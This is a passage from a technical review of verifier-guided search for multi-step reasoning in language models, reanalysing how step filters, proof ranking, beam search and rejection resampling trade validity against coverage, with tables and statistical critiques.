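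On that reading, the total number of proofs fell by 73% on EntailmentBank, from 389 to 104, and by 89% on Everyday Norms, from 45 to 5.

With the filter on, every average for Everyday Norms describes only five proofs of two trees. The average of 8.12 steps can't come from counting the five proofs equally, because their total would not be a whole number. It does fit if one tree had four proofs, the other had one, and each tree counted equally. A single proof may then have half the weight in the 79% average for premise use. The Everyday Norms averages point the same way as the EntailmentBank ones, but they add almost no evidence.

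With the filter on, the agreement score rises steeply on both datasets. Sprague and colleagues treat higher scores as a sign of better validity, but the score measures how well the forward model can recreate each conclusion, which is very nearly what the filter selects for. Removing low-scoring steps raises the average even if the score has nothing to do with validity, so only human judgments can settle whether the steps improved.

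### The surviving steps are better

For those judgments, Sprague and colleagues took one sample of steps from everything the search had explored and another from the top-ranked proof of each tree whose premise the system had recovered. They counted a step as valid if the guessed premise was true and, together with the other input, implied the original conclusion. They used a separate label for guesses that were true but did not imply the conclusion in this way.

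| Steps | Filter | Valid | True guess, conclusion does not follow | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All explored | Off | 40.4% | 6.4% | 53.2% |
| All explored | On | 72.5% | 0% | 27.5% |
| Top proofs | Off | 52.8% | 11.1% | 36.1% |
| Top proofs | On | 87.0% | 4.3% | 8.7% |

Turning the filter on raises validity by 32 points among all explored steps and by 34 points in top proofs, which is the experiment's best evidence that the filter works.

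The samples are small. The paper reports 50 steps for each row, but the percentages fit totals of 36, 47, 46 and 40 better. For example, 52.8%, 11.1% and 36.1% are 19, 4 and 13 out of 36, and no other total up to 50 gives all three. With these smaller samples, each gain has a margin of error of about 20 points, so both gains are real but their size is uncertain. The margin is probably wider for top proofs, because steps from the same proof tend to be good or bad together and few trees had any proof with the filter on.

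The annotators agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.48, compared with 0.72 in the similar study of SCSearch. Judging a guessed premise is harder than judging a conclusion because the annotator must also decide whether the guess is true. The annotators' standard of validity overlaps with the filter's own test, since both depend on whether the original conclusion can be recovered. But people applied the standard here, so the filter could still have done badly if the forward model had been inaccurate.

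By the odds formula from the previous section, a rise from 40.4% to 72.5% implies an r/f of about 3.9, meaning that valid steps are about four times as likely to pass the filter as invalid ones. With sampling error alone, the ratio could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 9.6. The estimate probably also overstates the filter's selectivity, because the two searches proposed different steps. With the filter on, fewer false statements enter the pool, so the step models work from better inputs and should make fewer errors. The corresponding ratio for top proofs is 6, but the system had also reordered the proofs by agreement score before the annotators saw them.

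A ratio of 3.9 does not show how many valid steps the filter discards. The filter could accept about 80% of valid steps and 21% of invalid ones, or about 40% and 10%. Sprague and colleagues do not report the acceptance rate for valid or invalid steps.

The human check on recoveries gives a rough estimate of how many whole proofs were lost. If 68% of the 389 unfiltered proofs on EntailmentBank ended in a correct recovery, about 265 recoveries were correct and 124 were wrong. With the filter on, 82% of 104 gives about 85 correct and 19 wrong. On these figures, the filter removed about 180 correct recoveries and 105 wrong ones. Some of the 180 may have deserved rejection, because a recovery can be correct even when an earlier step in its proof is not.

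### Premise use rises

Sprague and colleagues sum up their findings with the heading "Validators vastly improve quality at the cost of recall." Recall here means coverage, not the share of given premises that a proof uses. Among the proofs found, that share was higher with the filter on. It rose from 66% to 82% on EntailmentBank and from 48% to 79% on Everyday Norms, though the two trees behind the Everyday Norms result are limited evidence.

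They interpret high premise use as a sign of less hallucination, reasoning that a proof that uses more of its input contains less invented content. This is plausible because when a search skips a premise, the missing content has to come from somewhere else, and deductive agreement should reject a guess made to fill the gap.

But the rise may be partly due to selection, as in the volcano example. Suppose the 14 trees solved with the filter on were all among the 39 solved with it off, and their proofs used 82% of the premises in both runs. The unfiltered figure would then be 66% if the other 25 trees averaged 57%, which is plausible. In that case, the whole rise would occur without the filter improving any tree's proof.

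The filter keeps shallow trees more often than deep ones, which is also a reason to expect this kind of selection. In a one-step tree with one premise withheld, any proof has to use the one premise that remains, so premise use is automatically 100%. The filtered set is likely to contain a larger share of these easy cases. Average proof length on EntailmentBank fell from 7.74 steps to 4.11, which is consistent with this.

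Several of the failed searches that Sprague and colleagues illustrate left premises unused. In one Everyday Norms problem, the filtered search kept recombining a few premises and their consequences and never used the rest. In an EntailmentBank problem, the forward search used every premise, but the backward search did not, and the two did not connect. In another, the backward search never used "An animal requires oxygen to breathe," which it needed to recover the missing premise. If premise use were also measured on failed searches, the figures with the filter on would differ and might be much lower.

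The data support the claim that the surviving proofs used more of the premises, but not that filtering makes a given proof use more of them. Comparing only the trees solved both with and without the filter would separate selection from real improvement, but the paper does not include that comparison.

### Why so many samples did not save coverage

Allowing up to 40 guesses per backward step did not fully offset the filter's wrong rejections. The clearest case is depth 1, where coverage on EntailmentBank fell from 76% to 53% with the filter on. At that depth, the first round starts from the only possible pair, the goal and the one premise, and a single accepted guess that matches the withheld premise is enough.

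The proof counts suggest that the filter tends to reject all the successful guesses for a tree together. With the filter off, solved trees averaged ten proofs each. Turning it on reduced the total number of proofs to 27% of its former level. If the filter had kept each proof independently with a 27% chance, a tree with ten proofs would have kept at least one about 96% of the time, and the trees still solved would have averaged about three proofs. Instead, the number of solved trees fell to 36% of its former level, and those trees averaged more than seven proofs.

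This is an inference, since Sprague and colleagues did not record which steps the filter rejected or why. Uneven proof counts could produce part of the same pattern. If most solved trees had only one or two proofs and a few had dozens, even random rejection would remove every proof from many trees, but not from the few with dozens. The filtered search also explores different statements, so its proofs are not simply a subset of those found without the filter.

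The design still makes repeated rejection likely, because the same forward model checks all 40 guesses. If it cannot make a certain kind of inference, or always words the result in a way that the scoring model rates poorly, every guess that relies on that inference fails. The scoring model is also conservative. When Bostrom and colleagues tuned it to detect finished proofs, 95.8% of the matches it reported were real, but it found only 65.7% of the real ones. Sprague and colleagues may have used a different cut-off, but a scorer with this profile will tend to reject good guesses repeatedly for the same reason.

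The evidence is mixed on whether the very low coverage on Everyday Norms is due to the forward model having been trained only on school science. At depth 1, where the numbers are large enough to compare, filtered coverage was 52% of its unfiltered level on Everyday Norms and 70% on EntailmentBank, a gap barely larger than chance would allow. But in Sprague and colleagues' 2023 experiments, a forward search with SCSearch's heuristic and a related agreement check based on sentence embeddings reached the goal in 86% of Everyday Norms problems when no premise was missing. The model can evidently make forward inferences about everyday situations, and much of the difficulty must lie in guessing a premise with the right content and the right degree of generality.

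In one problem, the system failed to recover the withheld premise that it is polite to cover your mouth when coughing in a public location. It concluded only that the adult in line at this drugstore should cover his mouth, because it had no premise that would let it go from this person to people in general. Sprague and colleagues consider this failure a possible fault of the recovery score, and a more lenient standard would have counted the result as a success.

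### Errors that pass, and steps that may have been lost

With the filter on, 27.5% of explored steps were still invalid. Some of these errors exploit the way deductive agreement works.

In one example, the backward model was given "A reptile does not have fur" and a goal stating that animals in the taxonomic groups bird and reptile do not have fur. It guessed "Birds do not have fur," which is true and passed the filter. But the goal does not strictly follow from the two statements about fur, because neither mentions taxonomic groups. The forward model presumably supplied the missing step or produced something close enough for the scorer. A higher threshold might catch this case, though Sprague and colleagues add that it is unclear what the backward model should have written instead.

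Another error arises when an input already contains the conclusion. One premise listed three properties of a substance: it is highly reflective, conducts electricity and has a high melting point. The conclusion was just that it has a high melting point. No other premise was needed, but the backward model has to produce one, and it generated the statement that the substance is reflective and conducts electricity. The check then combines this statement with the original premise and recovers the conclusion, which follows from the original premise alone. Almost any harmless statement would pass. The generated statement may even be true, but it clutters the search. Sprague and colleagues suggest not pairing a conclusion with a premise that already entails it, but they left this for later work.

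Deductive agreement also does not check whether its inputs are true, so it cannot detect guesses based on a false statement, such as the one about grass and a cow in the first section.

Wrong rejections are harder to find than wrong acceptances because a discarded statement does not appear in the finished proof. In the most suggestive case, a goalkeeper named Cindy let in three goals, and her teammates voted to throw her off the team. The system correctly guessed that they should not have done so. The useful next step was to combine this guess with the premise about the vote. The search never built on that combination, and the filter had removed most of the statements the search generated. Sprague and colleagues could not tell whether the heuristic had failed to choose the pair or the filter had rejected the results.

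The filter does not cause every failure that occurs when it is on. In a problem about Alyssa, who had messaged Fred, the forward search had derived useful facts about the message and the backward search had a useful guess about borrowing. The backward heuristic never combined them, and a looser filter would not have changed that.

The filter may lose other proofs because of wording more than reasoning. The searches often produced slight restatements of the same information, which the shared-ancestry check was meant to prevent. Sprague and colleagues found that small changes in phrasing sometimes improved recovery, because the entailment model and the heuristics favour particular wordings. An unfiltered search produces many such variants and needs only one to score 0.7. Some of its higher coverage may come from these extra attempts at the same answer.

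### Simpler systems for comparison

Three simpler systems help interpret the coverage figures. The first, SCSearch, only reasons forwards. It recovered none of the missing premises at any depth where it could run, which confirms that the premises did not follow from the remaining statements.

The second variant searched only backwards, without a filter. It recovered 37% of the premises on full EntailmentBank trees and 12% on Everyday Norms, just below the 39% and 13% of the two-sided search, so forward steps added very little to coverage. Premise use was higher with forward steps than without them, at 66% against 59% on EntailmentBank and 48% against 32% on Everyday Norms. Neither search used a filter, and they solved nearly the same number of trees, so selection is a less likely explanation for this difference than for the rise that came with filtering.

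The third was a one-pass model, also a 3-billion-parameter T5, that read the premises and the goal and wrote the missing premise. It recovered 56% on full EntailmentBank trees, more than any of the searches and four times as many as the filtered system, but it produced no proof. When Sprague and colleagues withheld the goal as well, a version of the model still recovered 32%, even though there should be no way to know which of countless possible statements is missing without the goal.

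In one example, the model received four statements: the sun is a star, revolving around means orbiting, the earth revolves around the sun, and the earth is a planet. It answered "The moon orbits the earth," which was exactly the withheld premise, even though none of the four statements mentions the moon. Sprague and colleagues conclude that the model had learned which keywords tend to be missing from EntailmentBank problems, and that such shortcuts could account for more than half of its successes. On Everyday Norms, which was not in its training data, the model recovered 21%.

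The one-pass result shows why these systems should not be ranked by coverage alone. The one-pass model scores 56%, but in many cases it does not reason from the goal. A filter that lowered coverage by 25 points would look like a failure next to that score. Comparing the search with the filter on and off is fairer, since both searches have to build a derivation.

### What the filter costs in computing time

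Checking steps by generating text takes a lot of compute. In a round with the full 50 candidates, deductive agreement needs one forward inference for each of the 40 guesses, and abductive agreement needs two backward inferences for each of the 10 conclusions. These 60 extra generations raise the total from 50 to 110, or fewer if the duplicate check removes some candidates first. With the filter on, the system took one to two minutes per problem on full trees. SCSearch, which draws one sample per step and has no step filter, never took more than five seconds.

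Sprague and colleagues nevertheless report that the filter reduced the total time for a set of problems, although they give no timings for the unfiltered system. The filter saves time by reducing the number of pairs the heuristic has to score. Over 25 rounds, an unfiltered search can accumulate 1,000 guesses and 250 forward conclusions, which form 250,000 possible pairs. If a filter passed 40% of each, there would be 40,000. Checking time grows in proportion to the number of candidates, while the number of pairs grows with its square, so the filter is more likely to save time overall in a long search than in a short one.

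## Experiments that rank or resample steps instead of discarding them

The filter in the 2022 experiment both scored steps and discarded those it rejected, so the results cannot show whether proofs were lost because the verifier was inaccurate or because its rejections were final. Some other systems use similar scores only to rank steps or proofs. Others keep a fixed number of the best candidates, or always replace a step they reject.

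### Reordering finished proofs

After each search in the 2022 experiment, Sprague and colleagues' program also sorted the proofs it had found by the average agreement score of their steps.

Even with the filter off, step validity was higher in the top-ranked proofs (52.8%) than in the search as a whole (40.4%). Sorting the proofs did not reduce coverage because it removed none of them.

The 12-point difference is weak evidence that the sorting worked. With samples this small, the margin of error is about 21 points. The top proofs also came only from problems where the system had recovered the missing premise, which were probably the easier ones, while the wider sample included dead ends from every problem. In addition, a guess that really matches a withheld premise is true by construction, which meets half of the annotators' definition of a valid step. A better test would compare each tree's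 top proof with a random proof from the same tree, but the paper has no such comparison.

Averaging is also a doubtful way to score a proof. If the step scores are accurate probabilities, their average is the expected share of valid steps, not the chance that the whole proof is sound. A five-step proof with four steps at 0.99 and one at 0.1 averages 0.81, so it ranks above a two-step proof with both steps at 0.8. Yet the longer proof has at most a 10% chance of being sound, while the shorter one has a 64% chance if its errors are independent.

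### NLProofS and the weakest step

Yang and colleagues' system, NLProofS, scores a proof by its weakest step. It also gives the step model the goal as input so that the proposed steps are relevant. This encourages invalid steps, which the system relies on a verifier to catch.

The verifier is a small language model trained to tell valid steps from invalid ones. The valid examples came from EntailmentBank's proofs. A program made the invalid ones by removing a premise, swapping in an irrelevant premise, or copying a premise as the conclusion. A copied premise follows from the inputs, so the verifier learned to give low scores to some steps that are valid but useless.

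The search works as follows:

1. The step model writes one complete proof without any search, and the program stores it as a graph of statements and steps.
2. The program picks part of a proof from the graph at random, and the step model proposes several possible next steps.
3. Each proposed step receives the average of two scores, the verifier's and the step model's own likelihood.
4. A derived statement receives the lowest of its step's score and the scores of its inputs. Given premises score 1.
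5. If a step derives a new statement, or derives an old one with a higher score, the program updates the graph. When a round changes nothing, the program returns the best derivation of the goal.

The procedure has no threshold. A poor step stays in the graph until the search finds a better way to derive the same statement. The initial proof normally gives the system something to return. Taking the minimum also makes some pruning safe. Once the goal has a derivation that scores 0.6, the search can ignore any statement below 0.6, because nothing built on it can score higher.

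The table shows results on EntailmentBank problems with distractors. For the validity column, the researchers judged 100 steps from each system.

| System | Step validity | Premise set fully correct | Whole proof matches the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-pass model | 43% | 35.6% | 20.9% |
| Stepwise, no search | 65% | 56.5% | 31.8% |
| Full NLProofS | 77% | 58.8% | 33.3% |

Writing the proof step by step gained 22 points over the one-pass model. That gain is too large to be chance, but another group built the one-pass model, so part of the gap may come from differences in implementation. Yang and colleagues' own one-pass version matched 27.1% of the reference proofs. Verifier-guided search added another 12 points, which is about equal to the margin of error.

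The gains in the other columns are much smaller. Over five training runs per system, the rise in matching proofs is about 1.6 standard errors and the rise in correct premise sets about 2.1. The rise in premise use with the 2022 filter may have been partly due to selection, but selection of that kind cannot explain the increase in correct premise sets here, because all 340 test problems count. Proofs also became slightly longer, from an average of 2.7 steps to 2.9, compared with 3.2 in the reference trees. The search doubled the running time, to 4.4 seconds per problem.

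The search improved on the stepwise model only when it used the average of the verifier's score and the step model's likelihood. With the verifier's score alone, 29.7% of proofs matched, fewer than with no search. With the likelihood alone, 31.9% matched.

On RuleTaker, a dataset of simple sentences generated from templates, the verifier was far more accurate. Ranking by its score alone gave 99.0% correct proofs, against 84.2% without search. Part of the difference arises because RuleTaker also contains goals that no proof can reach, and a step model trained only on valid steps was never trained to give invalid ones low scores. But even on provable or disprovable goals that need three steps, accuracy rose from 65.0% to 94.3%. Ranking by the verifier's score alone therefore works when the verifier is accurate enough, which it was not on school-science proofs.

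### What the oracle test measured

Yang and colleagues then tested which component limited the system by giving each one access to the reference proof. The "oracle" step model added reference steps to its own proposals whenever the inputs to those steps were available. The "oracle" verifier gave every reference step a perfect score.

| Version | Proofs that match the reference |
|---|---|
| Ordinary NLProofS | 37.1% |
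| Oracle verifier | 37.9% |
| Oracle step model | 66.3% |
| Both | 75.2% |

These are validation problems, so the starting figure differs from the 33.3% above. The oracle step model adds 29.2 points. The oracle verifier adds 0.8 points on its own and 8.9 when combined with the oracle step model. A verifier can only promote steps that the step model has proposed, so it helps more when the proposals are better.

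The oracle verifier can still overrate invalid steps, because it scores every step outside the reference proof exactly as the ordinary verifier does. It removes only the underrating of reference steps, the error that makes a threshold filter lose proofs. In a system that ranks and keeps its candidates, removing that error gained less than one point with ordinary proposals. This suggests that low scores lead to few lost proofs when they do not permanently remove steps.

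The 29.2 points should be interpreted cautiously, because the oracle step model receives the annotators' own steps and the metric gives credit for exactly those steps. A proof tree must match the annotated tree in its premises, structure and intermediate conclusions. The volcano proof, for example, has two valid routes to its goal, but the metric would accept only the annotator's.

The problem is worse for longer proofs because the number of ways to combine premises in pairs grows quickly, from 3 with three premises to 15 with four and 105 with five. Most of these combinations may not give valid proofs. The set of premises is a safer measure because different valid trees often use the same premises.

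Step validity rose by 12 points while matches rose by only 1.5, which may be because matching misses valid proofs that no annotator wrote. If errors are independent, 65% validity over 2.7 steps gives about 31% fully valid proofs, and 77% over 2.9 steps gives about 47%, so the gain in fully valid proofs would be roughly 16 points.

### How much of the filter's gain is abstention

Ranking improved step validity less than discarding did. The odds that a step was valid rose by a factor of about 1.8 in NLProofS and 1.7 in the reordered 2022 proofs, compared with about 3.9 for the 2022 filter. The systems and samples differ, so only the direction of this difference is meaningful, not its size.

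Some of a filter's higher validity comes from abstaining on problems where none of the candidate proofs is sound. A system that only ranks must still return the least bad proof, while a filter can return nothing. Returning nothing keeps the bad steps out of the validity figure but lowers coverage.

A ranking system can also abstain, by withholding a finished proof whose score is low. It makes that decision after the search has compared the alternatives, so one low score early on cannot eliminate a route. Yang and colleagues came close to testing this when they used NLProofS's proof scores to separate true goals from goals borrowed from other problems. On problems with distractors, a true goal outscored a borrowed one about 91% of the time. But borrowed goals share few words with the premises, and a simple classifier can tell them from true goals almost perfectly. The result therefore provides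 little evidence about whether the score could separate sound proofs from unsound proofs of the same goal.

### Beam search ranks steps and then discards most of them

Beam search generates many candidate next steps, keeps a fixed number with the highest scores and continues from those. It uses no score threshold, but it permanently discards every candidate outside the top group.

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) compared this method with repeated sampling, in which the model writes complete solutions without guidance. They tested two 7-billion-parameter models on school and competition mathematics and measured the share of problems for which at least one solution reached the right answer. Two kinds of verifier guided the search: an outcome value model, which estimates the chance that a partial solution will end in the right answer,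 and a process reward model, which scores the correctness of the latest step.

With a single finished solution, beam search was clearly better, by more than 20 points with the process reward model on the school problems. Its advantage shrank as the number of solutions grew, and at 32 solutions repeated sampling led on those problems by about 5 points with the process reward model and 10 with the outcome model. On competition problems, repeated sampling led by nearly 30 points with the process reward model and about 20 with the outcome model. Beam search lost even though it generated eight candidate steps for every one it kept.

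Beam search fell further behind on harder problems. With the outcome model at 32 solutions, it trailed by 3 points on the easiest level of the competition problems and by 24 on the hardest. When the training data left out the hardest level, the deficit on that level was 33 points. Yet search is supposed to help most on hard problems, where sound solutions are rare.

Yu and colleagues examined why some searches that kept 8 of 64 candidates at each step failed. In 77% to 89% of the failures, depending on the model and dataset, the candidates at some step included at least one path that could still reach the right answer, but the outcome model ranked every such path too low to be kept. In the rest, the generator produced no such path at some step.

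That looks like the reverse of the NLProofS result, where the step model was the main limit. The two results are compatible if scoring errors lose solutions because steps are discarded early. NLProofS keeps low-scoring steps available, while this beam search removes 56 of 64 candidates each time. But the generators also differ a great deal, and Yu and colleagues' test for a usable path is lenient. On competition problems, they sampled 16 continuations from each of the 64 candidates and called a path usable if any continuation reached the right answer. One lucky continuation among 1,024 could therefore make a generation failure count as a selection failure.

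In a second experiment, which gives stronger evidence, the program drew candidates at random, favoring those with higher scores, instead of keeping the top eight. At every setting, this sampling kept at least one usable path more often than strict ranking did, by about 2 points on school problems and up to 12 on problems from a level not included in training.

At the most random setting, a candidate with the best possible score was only about 1.1 times as likely to be drawn as one with the worst, assuming scores lie between 0 and 1. Even so, this near-random choice beat strict ranking by 6 points on competition problems. If a quarter of the candidates are usable, eight random picks include at least one usable candidate about nine times in ten. The eight highest-scoring candidates can do worse when they share a mistake that was scored too highly. Yu and colleagues measured this gain only at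 individual selection stages and did not report how many more problems the randomised search would solve.

### When a wider beam makes results worse

A larger pool of candidates contains more good steps, but it also gives the verifier more chances to overrate a bad one. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, describe this with a simple model. Each candidate's score is its true quality plus random noise with standard deviation σ. One candidate is correct, and its quality exceeds that of the others by Δ. Among n − 1 wrong candidates, the luckiest receives a bonus of roughly

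σ√(2 ln(n − 1))

The correct candidate's expected score stays ahead as long as Δ is larger than this bonus, which gives a maximum useful pool of

1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²)

The formula allows about 3 candidates when the quality gap equals the noise, 8 when the gap is twice the noise, and 91 when it is three times the noise. In the experiments, a beam of width k generated k² candidates per step, so these limits allow widths of up to 1, 2 and 9. A modest improvement in the verifier therefore permits a much wider search.

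The experiments tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions from ten subjects. When the search ranked partial solutions by the probability the model assigned to their text, widening the beam from 1 to 4 lowered accuracy from 59.7% to 54.3% for Llama and from 42.4% to 38.5% for Mistral, and left Qwen's unchanged. When a trained process reward model ranked them instead, the same widening raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 points for all three. The standard errors are as large as 3.7 points, so individual changes are uncertain, but the contrast between the two scorers is consistent across the three models.

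Dalal and colleagues interpret the pattern as matching their formula, although they did not measure Δ or σ. Their model also cannot by itself explain why search would do worse than a single sample. If every score has the same amount of independent noise and the correct candidate has a higher average score, picking the top score finds it more often than picking at random, however large the pool. Wider search can then bring diminishing returns, but accuracy falls below that of a random choice only if scoring errors systematically favour wrong steps. Scoring by text probability may well produce such errors, since fluent and repetitive wording is easy to predict. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, near-random selection beat a trained verifier, which points to the same kind of error.

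### Rejecting a step and sampling another

If final rejection is the problem, a system can let the verifier reject a step but guarantee that some step always takes its place. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, do this for chains of reasoning that end in an answer. Their method, VGSC, uses two scores for each proposed step. V estimates the probability that the step is correct, given that the earlier ones are. Q estimates the probability that the model will reach the right answer if it continues from there. The program accepts the step with probability

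(V × Q)^α

A higher exponent α makes the program stricter. Suppose one step has a product of 0.72 and another has 0.36. At α = 1, the program accepts them with those probabilities, so the first step is twice as likely to pass. At α = 5, the probabilities fall to 19% and 0.6%, a ratio of 32. At α = 10, they are 3.7% and about 0.004%, a ratio of about 1,000.

The program proposes each step up to five times and takes the first proposal that passes. If it rejects all five, it picks one of them at random with weight w/(1 − w), where w is its acceptance probability. The denominator corrects for good steps being underrepresented among rejected ones. The program builds five chains independently this way and returns their most common answer.

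The method aims at a particular distribution, in which the chance of choosing a step is proportional to the model's own probability for it times w. Fadeeva and colleagues prove that any step accepted within the five tries follows this distribution exactly. If Z is the average acceptance probability at some point in the chain and C the maximum number of proposals, the program reaches the fallback with probability (1 − Z)^C. The distance between the actual and intended distributions is then at most

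B(1 − Z)^C / C

where B does not depend on C. The theorem assumes that the scores are exact and that every w stays a fixed distance away from 0 and 1. Like the guarantee for VGB, it leaves out the valid step that a verifier scores at zero.

Averaged over five benchmarks, the program reached the fallback on 46% of steps at α = 1 and on 71% at α = 20, so Fadeeva and colleagues understate its frequency when they call it relatively infrequent. On MATH, a set of competition problems close to the verifier's training data, the rates were 11% and 26%. On the harder OlympiadBench, they were 44% and 85%.

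From these rates, we can estimate how many chains would have finished if the program had abandoned a chain whenever all five proposals failed. MATH solutions average 8.4 steps and OlympiadBench solutions average 4.6. If failures were independent, about 38% of MATH chains and 7% of OlympiadBench chains would have finished at α = 1. At α = 10, about 15% of MATH chains and less than 0.1% of OlympiadBench chains would have finished.

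### Accuracy, tokens and strictness

The main comparison used a 1.5-billion-parameter generator with a 7-billion-parameter verifier, on two mathematics benchmarks and one each for science, common sense and logic puzzles.

| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | 47.9% | 587 |
| Vote over 25 samples | 56.2% | 14,778 |
| Vote over 25 samples, weighted by verifier | 59.4% | 14,791 |
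| Beam search on V | 46.0% | 19,837 |
| Beam search on V, with vote | 57.0% | 19,911 |
| Beam search on Q, with vote | 60.7% | 12,639 |
| VGSC, α = 1 | 59.5% | 10,138 |
| VGSC, α = 5 | 61.9% | 13,839 |
| VGSC, α = 10 | 63.1% | 15,179 |
| VGSC, α = 20 | 62.5% | 16,093 |

Accuracy rose with strictness up to α = 10, even though the program rejected all five proposals on two thirds of the steps at that setting. A threshold filter with that rejection rate would have stopped nearly every longer chain. Stricter scoring could therefore coincide with more solved problems, as long as the program still had to choose a step.

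In the cleanest comparison, beam search and VGSC both used only the step verifier's score, with five chains, five proposals per step and a final vote. Beam search averaged 57.0%, and VGSC at α = 10 averaged 61.8%. At such a high α, VGSC's fallback nearly always picks the highest-scoring of the five proposals, so randomness within a step cannot account for much of the gap. The gap more likely arises because VGSC's chains never compete with each other, whereas in beam search the descendants of one overrated chain can take all five places.

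Measurements of diversity support this. On 100 OlympiadBench problems, VGSC at α = 5 produced chains with a diversity score of 0.44, against 0.18 for beam search on V and 0.55 for unguided sampling. At least one chain was correct on 52 problems with VGSC, 43 with beam search and 46 with unguided sampling. VGSC's nine-problem lead over beam search is small, but its verifier guidance did increase coverage relative to unguided sampling.

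Beam search on V did worse than a single sample because a step can be correct without helping to solve the problem. On a problem that asked how many numbers in a certain sequence could all be prime, beam search kept writing out further terms, each with a verifier score of 1.000, and never began the argument. VGSC's useful steps scored between 0.90 and 0.99. A filter with a threshold of 0.9 would have kept both kinds of step without favouring the most trivial ones, which is an advantage here over ranking by validity alone. The estimate Q addresses the same weakness, and VGSC reached 63.1% using both scores, compared with 61.8% for V alone and 62.4% for Q alone.

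At α = 5, VGSC generated 30% fewer tokens than beam search on V but more than beam search on Q. Token counts also understate the computation needed to run a verifier larger than the generator. Fadeeva and colleagues estimate that VGSC at α = 10 needs over six times as much computation as a plain vote over 25 samples, and the paper does not show how well a plain vote would perform with that much computation.

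VGSC's lead also varied with the models. With a Llama generator, VGSC reached 63.3% against 61.1% for the best beam search, but used more than twice as many tokens. With Gemma, VGSC roughly matched the weighted vote, at 70.4% against 70.2%. With a much smaller verifier of about 20 million parameters, VGSC beat a plain vote by less than a point on average and did worse than the vote on common-sense questions.

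The best α is not settled either. On subsets of 100 problems, accuracy usually peaked at an α between 3 and 5 rather than at 10. A bound in the paper shows why a higher, stricter α can hurt. If the verifier's score for every complete chain is within 10% of the ideal, the intended distribution can shift, on a scale from 0 to 1, by at most 0.05 at α = 1, 0.44 at α = 10, and 0.74 at α = 20.

### Right answers from invalid steps

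All three recent studies count a solution as successful if its final answer is right, and none reports whether the steps were valid. Checking only the final answer is the wrong test for a proof. Resampling might produce more right answers while leaving invalid steps in the chains, particularly when the program falls back on a step it has just rejected.

One of Fadeeva and colleagues' examples shows how far the two measures can diverge. The question was whether "pink" would appear on a dictionary page with the guide words "parrot" and "property." It would, because it falls between them alphabetically. A plain vote gave the right answer, while VGSC and the weighted vote gave the wrong one, and Fadeeva and colleagues present this as a failure of the verifier. But in one of the chains counted as correct, the model argued that "pink" has nothing to do with the guide words, concluded that it would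 not be on the page, and then selected "yes." The verifier gave that chain a score of 0.001, which was right as a judgment of the reasoning.

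## Setting the threshold: sweeps and statistical guarantees

Filtering with a verifier's score requires choosing a threshold. The same verifier can be a lax or strict filter depending on that threshold, so an experiment that tests only one threshold measures only one of the possible filters.

### What a threshold trades

Suppose a step model proposes 100 steps, 60 of them valid, and a verifier scores each step between 0 and 1. Four settings might give these results:

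| Threshold | Valid steps accepted | Invalid steps accepted | Step validity (precision) | Valid-step acceptance rate (recall) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 40 | 60% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 56 | 16 | 78% | 93% |
| 0.7 | 42 | 6 | 88% | 70% |
| 0.9 | 24 | 1 | 96% | 40% |

Plotting the last two columns against each other gives a precision-recall curve. Each threshold corresponds to one point on the curve, and a better verifier shifts the whole curve. Raising the threshold can't raise recall, because it only removes steps. It normally raises precision, though precision can fall if the highest scores go to steps that share an error.

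The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If accepting an invalid step is as bad as rejecting a valid one, 0.5 is the best of the four settings, with 20 mistakes. If it is three times as bad, 0.7 is best, and if it is ten times as bad, 0.9 is. When the scores are accurate probabilities and a wrong acceptance is C times as bad as a wrong rejection, the verifier should accept steps that score above C/(C + 1).

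The settings differ far more for whole proofs. With four independent steps, each proposed once, at a threshold of 0.5, 37% of finished proofs are sound and 76% of the possible sound proofs get through. At 0.9, 85% of finished proofs are sound, but only 3% of the possible sound proofs get through. A low threshold is favoured when a person or a formal checker will examine the proof, because a false proof then does little harm. It does much more harm if someone acts on it unchecked. Wrongly rejecting a step matters less when the search has other routes to the goal.

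### The 2022 filter as a single point

The filter that Sprague and colleagues tested in 2022 has two thresholds, t_d for guessed premises and t_a for forward conclusions. Their paper doesn't report either value or vary them, so the gain in validity and the loss of coverage were measured at a single unknown setting. A looser filter might have kept most of the gain while losing much less coverage, but the results don't show whether it would. A sweep would need to vary the two thresholds separately, since one could be far too strict while the other rejected almost nothing.

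A guess counts as recovering the withheld premise if its recovery score reaches 0.7, the only threshold they report. This threshold affects measured coverage but isn't used to judge steps. The recovery score is the harmonic mean of word overlap and entailment probability, so it can't reach 0.7 if either is below 0.54, even when the other is 1.

This affects the near miss in the Everyday Norms problem about harming someone else. The premise has nine words and the system's guess has fourteen, and they share five, for an overlap of 0.43. That overlap alone was enough to rule the guess out, because even an entailment probability of 1 would have given a combined score of only 0.61. The entailment model gave the guess only 0.57, which makes the combined score about 0.49, so the guess would have counted only if the cut-off had been below one half.

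A lower cut-off would also admit more wrong answers. At 0.70, "acid rain is a pollutant" already counts as a recovery of "Acid rain causes water pollution." Sprague and colleagues list the best scores for eleven premises that the two-sided search recovered both with and without the filter. At a cut-off of 0.8, nine of them would still count without the filter and seven with it. At 0.9, four would count without it and five with it. Eleven premises are too few to compare the systems, but the reversal shows that the cut-off can change which one has higher coverage.

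### A sweep of the goal check

There is more evidence for SCSearch's goal check, the entailment model that decides whether a derived statement amounts to the goal. To set its threshold, Bostrom and colleagues labelled 150 pairs of derived statements and goals. They used cross-validation, training on part of the data, testing on the rest and rotating the parts. They then labelled another 150 pairs that the model was least sure of and added them to the training data.

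| Training of the goal check | Chosen threshold | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| General entailment data | 0.92 | 65.1% | 80.0% |
| With 150 labelled pairs | 0.83 | 91.3% | 60.0% |
| With 150 more, harder pairs | 0.81 | 95.8% | 65.7% |

The row with the lowest threshold has the highest precision because each row describes a different scorer. Even at a threshold of 0.92, more than a third of the matches reported with the first model were wrong.

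The percentages are also less exact than they look. All six are consistent with a test set containing 35 true matches, of which the final model found 23 while raising one false alarm. With those counts, sampling error alone means that the true precision could be from about 80% to 99% and the true recall from about 49% to 79%.

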